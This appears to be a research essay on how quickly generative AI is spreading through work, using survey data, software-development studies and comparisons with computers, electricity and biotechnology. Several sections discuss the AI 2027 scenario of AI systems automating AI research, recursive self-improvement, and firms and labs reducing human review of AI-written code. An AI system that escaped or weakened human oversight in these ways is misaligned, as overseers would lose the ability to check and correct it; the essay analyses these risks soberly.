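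*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Census releases by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives 24.2% and then 25.0% for the first two surveys under the new name, after 24.6% in the last survey under the old one. The initial small drop means little by itself, because the rate fell further in early 2026, from 18.9% to 17.5%, between two surveys with the same wording.

A better test compares each panel's answers before and after the change. The Census Bureau divides its sample into six panels and surveys each one every twelve weeks, so the first two panels to see the new term had last answered in the summer, when the survey used the old one. Reported use rose from 21.8% to 24.2% in one panel and from 22.4% to 25.0% in the other. The national rate had risen by a similar amount, 3.1 percentage points, in the twelve weeks before the change. The new wording therefore probably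 had little overall effect, though two panels are too few to rule out an effect of about one percentage point.

### How much people use it, and to what effect

Far fewer people use AI intensively than use it at all. In November 2025, according to Allen, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, 35% had used it in the previous week, and 12% had used it every day. A mid-2025 Gallup survey found that 8% of workers used AI daily. Use outside work was higher. *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026) cites survey data showing that more than half of working-age Americans had used generative AI by August 2025.

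In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69% of firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it themselves in a typical week, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. This shows that many of the people who decide how to deploy AI had little experience of using it, though it does not show how much other workers, such as programmers or call centre agents, use it.

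Most businesses that used AI had also changed little to do so. In the Census Bureau's detailed supplement for the same winter, 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports from the same supplement that 64% of adopters had changed nothing about the business. About 15% had trained existing staff, 15% had built new workflows, and just over 1% had hired anyone with AI skills. Many factory owners first used electric motors in much the same way, putting one where the steam engine had been.

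Firms report correspondingly small effects. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than 90% of executives said that AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% said it had not affected productivity. In the Census supplement, 95.7% of firms reported no change in employment, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. The answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI.

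These answers make a large effect on jobs before early 2026 unlikely, but they could easily miss a small one. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years and reduce employment by 0.7%. Yotzov and colleagues call these effects sizable, and across a whole economy they would be. Inside one company, a productivity gain of half a percent a year would be hard to notice and harder to attribute to AI. (Employees in the United States, asked the same question, expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.)

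An average can also hide effects on particular groups. Esposito and Zhang (2026), who both list the AI company micro1 as an affiliation, review studies of employment records in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*. They cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative decline in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Another, by Humlum and Vestergaard, used Danish records and ruled out effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours two years after adoption.

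Esposito and Zhang found no relation between an industry's exposure to language models and its job gains or losses through early 2026. Their model of slow diffusion predicts this, but they concede that they would see the same result if AI had no effect at all.

Early signs suggest that AI's effects grow as firms use it more deeply. AI has taken over some of employees' tasks at still only about a tenth of the firms that have adopted it. Among those firms, Tabarrok reports that the share saying it had taken over a large number of tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also found that firms using AI in more functions, and investing more in reorganising around it, were more likely to report job cuts. This is a correlation, and the firms may have differed in other ways, but it suggests that the number of adopters is a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs.

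### Payments and differences between countries

Payment records don't depend on how respondents interpret a survey question. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, counts how many of its business customers pay AI companies. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses in Ramp's index did so in September 2026, when the Census rate was about 24%.

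Ramp's index is more than twice the Census figure, even though it misses customers who use only free tools or AI features built into other software. The most likely reason is that Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American businesses, and firms that manage their spending through newer software may also be quicker to buy AI. The index is more useful for following changes among similar firms than for estimating how many businesses use AI. It shows larger differences between industries than between firms of different sizes, with information and finance far ahead of construction and restaurants.

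Comparisons between countries can have the same problems. If a change of wording can add several percentage points to the American figure within weeks, a gap of that size between two national surveys that ask different questions may not reflect any difference in AI use.

Yotzov and colleagues avoided this by asking executives in all four countries the same questions. American executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 2.25% over three years, compared with the four-country average of 1.4%. All four countries are rich, so the survey does not show whether poorer countries are adopting AI as quickly, or whether they use it less intensively once they have it, as happened with many earlier technologies.

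### When to start the clock

Whether AI is spreading unusually fast depends on when one starts counting. Esposito and Zhang cite the Real-Time Population Survey's tracker, in which the share of employed Americans using generative AI for their jobs rose from 33% in mid-2024 to 45% in the second quarter of 2026. AI reached that 45% about three and a half years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The personal computer had reached only 25% of workers seven years after the first mass-market machines went on sale in 1977, and the internet had reached 26% five years after it opened to commerce in 1995.

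That comparison is unfair to the computer because it sets ChatGPT, the product that made generative AI popular, against the machines of 1977, an early and much cruder stage of personal computing. Esposito and Zhang separate three dates for each technology: the breakthrough, the first usable product and the mass standard. For computing, these are the microprocessor in 1971, the first mass-market PCs in 1977 and the IBM PC in 1981. For AI, they choose AlexNet, an image recognition network from 2012, OpenAI's text generator GPT-2 from February 2019, and ChatGPT. In their own comparison, they count the years from the first usable product.

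| Technology | Share of employed Americans using it at work | Years since first usable product | Years since mass standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer, 1984 | 25% | 7 | 3 |
| Personal computer, 1993 | 46% | 16 | 12 |
| Internet, 1997 | 16% | 2 | – |
| Internet, 2001 | 42% | 6 | – |
| Generative AI, mid-2024 | 33% | about 5 | under 2 |
| Generative AI, spring 2026 | 45% | about 7 | about 3.5 |

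(Esposito and Zhang give no separate mass standard for the internet.)

AI has spread through workplaces at about the pace of the internet if you count from GPT-2, and much faster if you count from ChatGPT. GPT-2 is a debatable starting point because it was a research model that OpenAI at first released only in part, whereas anyone with enough money could buy an Apple II in 1977. Counting from GPT-2 therefore probably makes AI's spread look slower than it was. The two authors' tie to an AI company matters little here, since the usage figures come from public surveys and the authors' choice of starting date makes AI look less exceptional.

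AI has spread faster than the personal computer, measured from either start date. The computer took about sixteen years from its first usable product to reach the share of workers that AI has now. AI would have been equally slow only if counted from around 2010, before AlexNet.

Generative AI has also spread faster at home than personal computers or electricity did. Esposito and Zhang report that 39% to 45% of adults used it at home five to six years after GPT-2, which is two to three years after ChatGPT. Personal computers took 22 years from 1977 to reach that share of households, and electricity took 26 years from 1896, when a line began to carry power from Niagara Falls. AI's true lead is probably larger, because household figures overstate how many people used the older technologies by counting a whole family when only one member is an owner.

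It is much less clear whether AI is spreading through businesses faster than electricity did. Esposito and Zhang note that electric motors supplied a tenth of factory power eight years after the Niagara line opened, while 24% of businesses used AI by October 2026. But the motor figure is a share of the power used, while the AI figure includes any business that used AI for at least one task in the previous two weeks. The comparable figure for AI would be the share of work done with it, which is probably far below 24%. Changing the start date would not make the two figures comparable.

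AI's small effects on productivity are not surprising on either timeline, since factories had electric motors for decades before the productivity gains came.

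## Could AI spread faster than earlier technologies did?

Generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer did, but most firms that use it have changed little about how they work. Forecasts based on facts like these differ sharply. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argued in the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Two weeks earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become far more capable than people.

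### The case for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI methods, products and adoption advance at different speeds. A laboratory can improve a method in months, but reliable products take longer, and reorganising work around them takes longer still. Benefits and harms mostly come when people use AI, so the slower stages determine how soon they arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this would be true however fast methods improved.

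Narayanan's point about the bar exam is part of his and Kapoor's broader claim, quoted in the Second Thoughts newsletter essay *Lab vs. Life*, that the tasks easiest to measure are the least like real professional work. In early 2025, for example, AI excelled at self-contained coding problems, but its effect on real software engineering still looked modest.

Many products also improve only through use. The program AlphaZero surpassed every human chess player after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because a mistake on the road can kill someone and developers had to expand their trials gradually. Much of what an AI system would need to know about a workplace is also tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and never write down.

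Adoption is slowest where errors can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will reoffend or mistreat a child. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. Some hospitals tried a more ambitious tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use.

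Some new knowledge requires experiments on people, as in drug trials, or on whole economies. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies should not let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly. They also doubt that any AI could greatly outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuasion. If they are right, AI would be less able to overcome all these obstacles.

Narayanan and Kapoor later clarified in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep improving rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis. They also say that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made efficient, while the main delays lie elsewhere. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious.

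They also dismiss a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months. They point out that curious people will try a free product long before anyone reorganises work around it, and that a year later ChatGPT had only about 200 million users. The first point still holds, but the second is now much weaker because ChatGPT has passed a billion users.

### The case for years

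*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, when the boldest ones will set the pace. A hospital that bought a sepsis predictor needed meetings, contracts, IT staff and training, while a doctor who wants a second opinion from a chatbot needs only a phone. In 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. Its owner briefly took it down, and people went back to asking it for facts once it was restored.

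The main reason to expect AI to spread faster than electricity is that the wires, phones and computers it needs are already in place, so a company can offer a new capability to everyone at once. The AI Futures Project adds that a language model fits into existing work much as a human assistant does, because people can explain what they want in ordinary words. Unlike a factory motor, which could not help redesign the factory, an AI system can write the software that connects it to a firm's records. More capable systems might do much more of this work themselves.

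Both sides cite figures on doctors' use of AI. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The questions differ, but a sixfold gap is too wide for either figure to be strong evidence on its own. At most, the figures show that individual doctors can start using AI without waiting for a hospital to approve it.

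The more radical part of the case, as in *AI 2027*, depends mostly on adoption by AI laboratories, the government and the military, and very little on adoption by hospitals or ordinary firms. Laboratories face little regulation, know how to use AI and can try a new model before anyone else. If AI does more of their research, it helps produce a better model, which can then do even more research. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. In the scenario, large numbers of AI systems working as researchers watch experiments constantly and stop the unpromising ones early, which frees computing power for better ones.

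AI could therefore change enormously inside a few laboratories while the wider economy looked much the same. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat progress inside laboratories as a separate question from diffusion in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction. They note that some people find fast progress in laboratories and slow adoption outside especially worrying together, because outsiders would see little of the progress until a laboratory decided to deploy the result.

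The AI Futures Project also responds to the example of self-driving cars. Because teenagers learn to drive in a few months, it attributes the car's two decades of development to how much data the software needed, and it sees no reason to assume that future systems will need as much. This is a fair point about learning to drive, but it gives less reason to think that regulators, insurers and passengers would accept a car sooner, and their acceptance is a separate source of delay.

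### Causes and definitions

Part of this dispute is about words. In late 2025 the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They define strong artificial general intelligence (strong AGI) as AI systems that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. Both sides agree that AI will broadly be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI will not be normal at all if developers build and deploy it within a decade.

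"Normal" is a confusing label for the slower view, because Narayanan and Kapoor also apply it to electricity and the internet, and they expect AI to eventually automate most cognitive tasks. A forum post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, argues that it is the wrong word for such a large change. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique from 2026, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about diffusion, but argues that a slow change can still be unlike any earlier one, because previous technologies complemented human thought and AI imitates it. Adoption figures can't settle that question, because it is about how to classify AI rather than how fast it will spread.

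The dates people quote also depend on definitions. Sarma and colleagues describe a survey of AI researchers that gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates could both be right despite being 69 years apart, because they refer to different milestones, though the survey also found that wording alone can move answers by ten to fifteen years.

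A large disagreement about causes remains. *AI 2027* argues that a laboratory could build strong AGI largely by automating its own research. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers would have to learn over a long period from the problems that deployed systems meet in the outside world, which would limit the pace. If they are right, the slow reorganisation of law firms and factories is one of the best guides to how soon AI will become dangerous or transformative, but if *AI 2027* is right, it is nearly irrelevant.

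Both sides also regard the pace as partly a matter of choice. Narayanan and Kapoor present their thesis as both a prediction and a prescription. In July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo and his co-author Thomas Larsen called for an international deal to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade. If governments agreed and AI then advanced slowly, the delay would not be evidence against Kokotajlo and Larsen's account of the causes.

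### How a bottleneck limits the gain

A bottleneck is a step that holds up everything else. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and for 30 of them people are waiting for tests, approvals or deliveries that nobody can hurry. If AI does the other 70 days of work ten times faster, that work takes 7 days and the whole project takes 37, which is 2.7 times faster than before. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 30 days, so it could be at most 3.3 times faster.

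The general formula is:

overall speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/k)

Here f is the share of the original time that AI cannot shorten, and k is how many times faster it makes the rest. As k grows, the speed-up approaches 1/f. The whole process can become ten times faster only if f is below 10%.

Once the project is down to 37 days, making the AI ten times faster again saves only about six more days. Halving the wait instead saves 15 days and makes the project 4.5 times faster than it was at the start. Firms that adopt AI therefore have a growing incentive to shorten, automate or skip the steps that AI has not sped up.

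Neither side disputes this arithmetic. Their joint statement says that when AI automates one part of AI research, something else will hold the research back. They disagree about how large the fixed share is and whether AI can reduce it. The AI Futures Project, for instance, expects a superintelligent system to help cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no improvement in a system's design can remove obstacles outside it.

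Even if bottlenecks limit the speedup to a factor of 3.3, a transformation that would otherwise take 40 years would take about 12. Bottlenecks are therefore a strong argument against everything happening in a year, but a much weaker argument that AI will spread as slowly as electricity did.

### Writing more code and shipping it

Software development is the best place to look for bottlenecks, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record each step. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next.

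The study covered three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents work on a task alone. The table shows the increase each generation added after about five to seven months.

| Outcome | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
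| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 10% | 20% | – |

Together, the three generations raised commits by about 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. The gains were smaller closer to finished software, where people still had to review changes and decide what to ship.

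The contrast between 180% and 30% makes AI look slightly less useful than it is. The 180% includes the effect of autonomous agents, but Demirer and colleagues did not estimate the agents' effect on releases because agents could not publish releases themselves. Without the agents, commits rose by about 140% and releases by the same 30%. The number of releases also doesn't show how much each one contains, so developers who put three new features into a version instead of one would have achieved more without raising the count.

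The gap is still too large for these problems to explain easily. If AI made developers 2.4 times faster at one part of the work and releases rose only 1.3 times, the formula above implies that AI did not speed up about 60% of the work. This is a rough illustration, since no project divides so neatly. Demirer and colleagues used a more elaborate model and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, extra code would be useless without extra human work to match, and 0.25 is not far above that.

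After software is built, people still have to start using it. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in the apps' first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, and the data cannot separate these explanations. Software that companies write for their own use isn't listed in these marketplaces, so some of AI's most valuable effects could be missing from the data.

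One result supports the view that AI could spread faster. When Demirer and colleagues fitted their model to autocomplete and applied it to interactive agents, it greatly underestimated how many more pull requests developers would make. Newer tools seem to help directly with later stages of the work, which moves the bottleneck. The 30% estimate therefore applies to the tools developers had by early 2026, and later tools may do better.

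### What one company did to double its output

One company's records show what it can take to get past a bottleneck. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software firm whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests merged into the firm's code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

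The firm reached its target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The researchers attribute only part of this rise to AI. Their main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is that using AI multiplied output by 1.46. Some stricter methods gave smaller and less certain effects, though those methods may understate a benefit that grows with use.

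The median pull request nearly doubled in size, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance, so developers did not simply split their work into smaller pieces to hit the target. But AI raised output by 44% in projects that the firm had started since 2022 and by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. Factory owners similarly gained most from electric motors in new buildings.

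Each reviewer soon had about twice as many pull requests to check. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an automated system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became more superficial. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%.

He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that the firm later reversed. That is reassuring, but the reversal rate would not reveal code that works today but nobody will understand in two years. Human checking had caused the firm's bottleneck, and the firm got past it partly by doing less checking. This fits the AI Futures Project's expectation that competition will push firms to hand over control, and it counts somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that market forces will keep people supervising AI.

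AI could spread unusually easily at this firm, which sold software, encouraged experiments and set no limit on spending. Its monthly spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer. Since even this firm needed ten months, a bank with forty-year-old systems will probably need far longer. But ten months is still far shorter than the four decades American factories took to electrify.

The two software studies disagree about why developers' gains from AI grew. Demirer and colleagues think better models were mainly responsible. The other study, by He and colleagues, found that a developer's gains rose with accumulated use, while AI users gained no clear advantage over non-users after a new model came out. Their test of new models was weak, because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release they studied. The cause matters for forecasts because gains can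 spread as quickly as a software update if they come mainly from better models, but more slowly if each person and firm has to learn through practice.

### Where checking is slow and where it is quick

Scientists have run into a similar bottleneck. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and only about 25% said it had shrunk. Google, which sells AI, helped produce the survey, and people are poor judges of their own time savings. In a 2025 trial described by Sarma and colleagues, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The backlog result is more credible than the reported time savings because it doesn't make AI look good.

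The microbiologist José Penadés had spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* recounts how he described the problem to the company's AI system, Co-Scientist, without telling it his unpublished answer. Within two days, Co-Scientist returned five possible explanations, with his ranked first. Penadés could recognise the right one because his laboratory had already done the experiments. A team without that evidence would have gained a much better starting point but would still have needed to test the idea.

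Progress looks much faster where a computer can check the work. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising the AI. GitHub rebuilt part of its software as more than 800,000 lines of new code in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026).

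These rewrites are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI's benchmark results have little to do with real engineering, but they fit the bottleneck calculation. The old program shows exactly what the new one should do, so engineers can compare the two automatically, and users don't have to change their habits. The share of the work that AI doesn't speed up is therefore small, so the whole job can become many times faster.

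Mathematics has the same advantage, because proof-checking software can verify an argument without an experiment. The joint statement of 2025 predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. But AI systems had already disproved a central conjecture in geometry by the time *AI is Not Normal Technology* appeared in 2026, and they have since proved several more famous conjectures. Both sides underestimated how soon AI would make discoveries that a computer can check. Whether biology or economics will follow as quickly depends on how much of the work in those fields is waiting for real-world results.

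### Research inside the laboratories

AI research falls between mathematics and biology in how quickly ideas can be tested. Much of the work is programming, and computers can score many of the results, but large experiments take time and expensive chips. There is little public evidence of how much of this work AI now does, because the AI laboratories hold the best records.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public GitHub code of 224 organisations working on AI. It found traces of AI in 17% of recent pull requests, up from none in early 2024. The true share is certainly higher, since many developers submit AI-written code under their own names. Public code may also differ from the code that laboratories keep private. Human review tended to decline as signs of automation increased. Pull requests with traces of AI were typically about 8 percentage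 points less likely than others to receive human review, but that gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors equally, so a few very active people may account for it.

Measured AI capability has grown faster. The evaluator METR tracks the time horizon of AI models, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Sarma and colleagues report that the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) puts the recent doubling time at 3.6 months and the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours.

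A longer time horizon shows that AI could do more of the research, but not that research is getting faster. Writing about automation in general, Sarma and colleagues say that laboratories may need more of it just to maintain their current pace as problems get harder. According to the newsletter Second Thoughts, the *AI 2027* team estimated that AI was speeding up AI research by only 17% as much as they had predicted for that date.

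More recent results suggest that AI progress has accelerated. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR analysed OpenAI's records of how well its models predict text they have not seen. The models' error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, although earlier trends would have suggested a slowdown. The figure comes from one company and does not separate AI's contribution from that of more computing power or better human ideas. Still, one would expect to see such a result early in a self-improvement loop, and it makes Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 judgement that the field was "nowhere close" to one look much less secure.

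### What would count against each view

Narayanan and Kapoor say that their view of AI as a normal technology will have failed or stopped being useful if developers build and deploy strong AGI by about 2035. They also concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Because they do not count changes in capability alone as evidence against their view, the most useful earlier evidence would come from adoption. Their view would be hard to defend if hospitals, banks and governments handed consequential decisions to AI within a year or two of each new model, or if software releases and use began to rise as fast as the amount of code.

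Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect slow progress should reconsider if 50% of AI research is automated. If leading laboratories passed that point and advanced no faster, the *AI 2027* view would lose support, because something other than researchers' labour would be holding them back. Narayanan and Kapoor's view would also gain support if laboratory-trained systems repeatedly failed in unfamiliar workplaces and developers could fix the failures only by collecting data there.

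Economic statistics are of limited help because small effects on productivity are consistent with slow integration, with the early part of a J-curve, and with a technology whose most important changes are still inside laboratories. The AI Futures Project can always reply that adoption will never be lower than it is today, and that more capable systems will overcome today's obstacles. That could be true, but if it were false, current adoption figures could not show it.

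Records from inside the laboratories would be a better test. Companies could report what share of their experiments AI systems design and run, how long a typical improvement takes from idea to working model, and how much of that time is spent waiting for computing power. Sarma and colleagues recommend that laboratories start collecting these measures in a standard form, but note that each has little reason to share them unless its competitors do.

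## How quickly has biotechnology come into use?

Biotechnology is the use of living organisms, cells and their molecules to make products. Much of the work is unavoidably slow, because a crop needs a season to grow and it may take years to learn whether a medicine helps patients. Yet some biological products have spread faster than AI, while others have reached very few people.

| Product | Invention | First product | Years between | Use since then |
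|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibody medicines | A method for making identical antibodies, 1975 | Muromonab, for kidney transplants, 1986 | 11 | More than 200 on the market |
| Genetically modified crops | First modified plants, 1983 | Flavr Savr tomato, 1994 | 11 | Over 90% of American soybeans, maize and cotton, but almost none in most of the European Union |
| CRISPR gene editing | Demonstration in a test tube, 2012 | Casgevy, for inherited blood disorders, 2023 | 11 | 39 patients outside trials by September 2025 |
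| mRNA vaccines | Injected mRNA produces protein in mice, 1990 | Covid-19 vaccine, 2020 | 30 | Billions of doses in the first year |

Three of the four technologies took eleven years to reach a first product. This is partly a coincidence, since one could choose other starting dates, but the wait for a first product is clearly a poor guide to how widely a technology spreads afterward. After the same wait, modified crops spread to most of America's soybean fields, while CRISPR reached a few dozen patients.

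### The myth of the biotech revolution

In the early 1970s Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen developed ways to move genes from one organism to another. The first medicine made with these methods, human insulin from engineered bacteria, went on sale in 1982. Ten years is quick for a medicine, but doctors had used animal insulin since the 1920s and knew it worked. Many investors and policy analysts expected genetic engineering to revive a drug industry struggling to find new medicines.

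In *The myth of the biotech revolution* (2004), Nightingale and Martin found that a range of the industry's outputs had not kept pace with its spending on research and development. According to MercatorNet's *Is the biotech revolution a myth?*, regulators approved about as many new drugs in 2002 as twenty years earlier, although worldwide spending had risen tenfold. Only a handful of successful new medicines had come from genetic engineering.

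Nightingale and Martin concluded that medical biotechnology was following the usual pattern of slow, incremental diffusion. According to BioEdge's *Is the biotech revolution a myth?*, they argued that the body is so complex that understanding a disease does not necessarily lead to a treatment. Companies had also made the easiest products first. Hopkins, Martin and colleagues (2007) assessed technological, clinical and organisational change in a longer paper, and also found that biotechnology had been slow to produce significant new medicines.

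Other figures from the period support them. PharmaTimes' *US drug approvals study ‘refutes industry R&D myths’* (2006) reports that American drug companies' R&D spending grew by 147% between 1993 and 2004, while their applications for drugs with new active molecules grew by 7%. Many of the products that reached the market changed little for patients. *Disappointing biotech*, a BMJ article, sorted European biotechnology medicines by what they added to existing treatment, and counted 15 as therapeutic innovations, 22 as somewhat safer or more convenient, and 24 as copycat products.

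But new drugs per dollar is an awkward measure of how widely biotechnology has spread. In *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell shows that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of R&D fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, so the decline began long before genetic engineering. He attributes much of it to the success of older drugs. When a good drug loses its patent, it becomes cheap, and companies turn to diseases that are harder to treat. Biotechnology could therefore have spread widely through the industry while the number of new drugs per dollar kept falling.

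Those who see a revolution often count patents and scientific articles, a measure with the opposite fault. Niosi and McKelvey (2018), in *Relating business model innovations and innovation cascades*, cite the rapid growth of both, including about 270,000 articles on stem cells between 1980 and 2015. They concede that patents indicate invention well but not innovation, and in their list of landmarks they describe stem cell therapy as mostly experimental. The two sides were partly measuring different stages of the same process.

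### How the verdict has aged

Nightingale and Martin reached their conclusion fairly early. Their research project covered 1975 to 2001, according to the University of York's *The Impact of Genomics on Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry*. Later work suggests that most medicines based on the discoveries of the 1970s would not have appeared by 2001.

In *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation*, McNamee and Ledley (2017) used the growth of scientific publications to estimate how long new technologies take to yield approved drugs. For each technology, they fitted an S-curve to the logarithm of the total number of papers. They dated the technology's start to when growth accelerated most sharply, and its maturity to when growth slowed most sharply. Cancer drugs that were biological products, or were designed by chemists to act on a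 known target, won their first approval an average of 44 years after the technology's start and 14 years after its maturity. For a broader set of drugs approved between 2010 and 2014, the median time from the technology's start to approval was 36 years.

Earlier studies that McNamee and Ledley cite found lags of only 17 to 24 years, mostly because they started counting later, from the discovery or funding behind a particular drug. All these figures leave out the failures, as do the average lags for earlier technologies.

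Antibody medicines have followed roughly this timetable. Antibodies are proteins that the immune system uses to recognise its targets, and monoclonal antibodies are identical copies of a single antibody. The first to reach the market, in 1986, was a mouse protein. BioPharm International explains that patients' immune systems reacted against such proteins, which limited their use. Researchers then spent years replacing the mouse parts with human ones. Approvals accelerated noticeably from 2014, according to *Technological advancements in antibody-based therapeutics for treatment of diseases*. *Recent Advances in Atomic-Resolution NMR Investigations of Monoclonal Antibodies* puts total approvals at more than 200, with about 20 new ones a year.

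Total drug approvals have also risen. Scannell reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 20 to 30 new drugs a year until around 2010. The FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) gives an average of about 47 a year for 2016 to 2025. Of the 46 approved in 2025, 12 were biologics, which are medicines made from living cells or their products. Strohl's *Structure and function of therapeutic antibodies approved by the US FDA* (2026) counts ten antibody-based medicines that year. DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Mid-Year Review* (2025) reports that 16 of the 50 new drugs in 2024 were biologics.

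These totals leave out most vaccines and gene therapies, because a different centre within the FDA approves them. Including that centre's approvals raises the 2025 total from 46 to 58. Biologics have a large market, and La Merie Publishing (2026) tracks sales of more than 400 of them.

"Slow" therefore still seems right, but "incremental" now seems less accurate. Biologics make up a quarter to a third of the FDA's main list of new drugs and have changed the treatment of several cancers and autoimmune diseases. They are still only a small part of the medicine people take, however. Half of the new drugs of 2025 were for rare diseases, and Scannell notes that cheap generic drugs, nearly all of them conventional chemicals, fill more than 90% of American prescriptions.

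### Modified crops in America and Europe

American farmers adopted genetically modified crops much faster than doctors adopted antibodies. Soybeans that survive the weedkiller glyphosate went on sale in 1996, allowing farmers to spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. According to the US Department of Agriculture, herbicide-tolerant varieties rose from 17% of soybean acreage in 1997 to 68% in 2001 and 94% in 2014. A logistic curve through the first two points rises from 10% to 90% in about seven and a half years, almost the same time as for hybrid corn in Kentucky.

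The reasons are similar too, since farmers could again test the seed cheaply on one field. Patents gave companies a reason to invest. *Agricultural R&D, technology and productivity* reports that a 1980 US Supreme Court decision made it possible to patent living organisms, and that Monsanto was responsible for 39 of the 54 genetic modifications approved for commercial use by about 2010. Most of them made soybeans, maize or cotton resistant to insects or herbicides. The technology spread quickly in a few crops that covered huge areas, but spread much less in others.

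Farmers in the European Union grow only one genetically modified crop, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998, nearly all of it in Spain and Portugal. European law requires special approval for a crop because it is genetically modified, whereas American regulators look mainly at the finished product. The EU approved no new modified crops between late 1998 and 2004. A 2015 change in the law let member states ban cultivation without showing that a crop was harmful, and more than half did.

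Public opinion made these laws possible. The first large shipments of modified soybeans arrived in 1996, the year the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. Trust in food regulators was low, and supermarkets soon began removing modified ingredients from their own products. Farmers then had little reason to plant a crop that shops did not want, even where it was legal.

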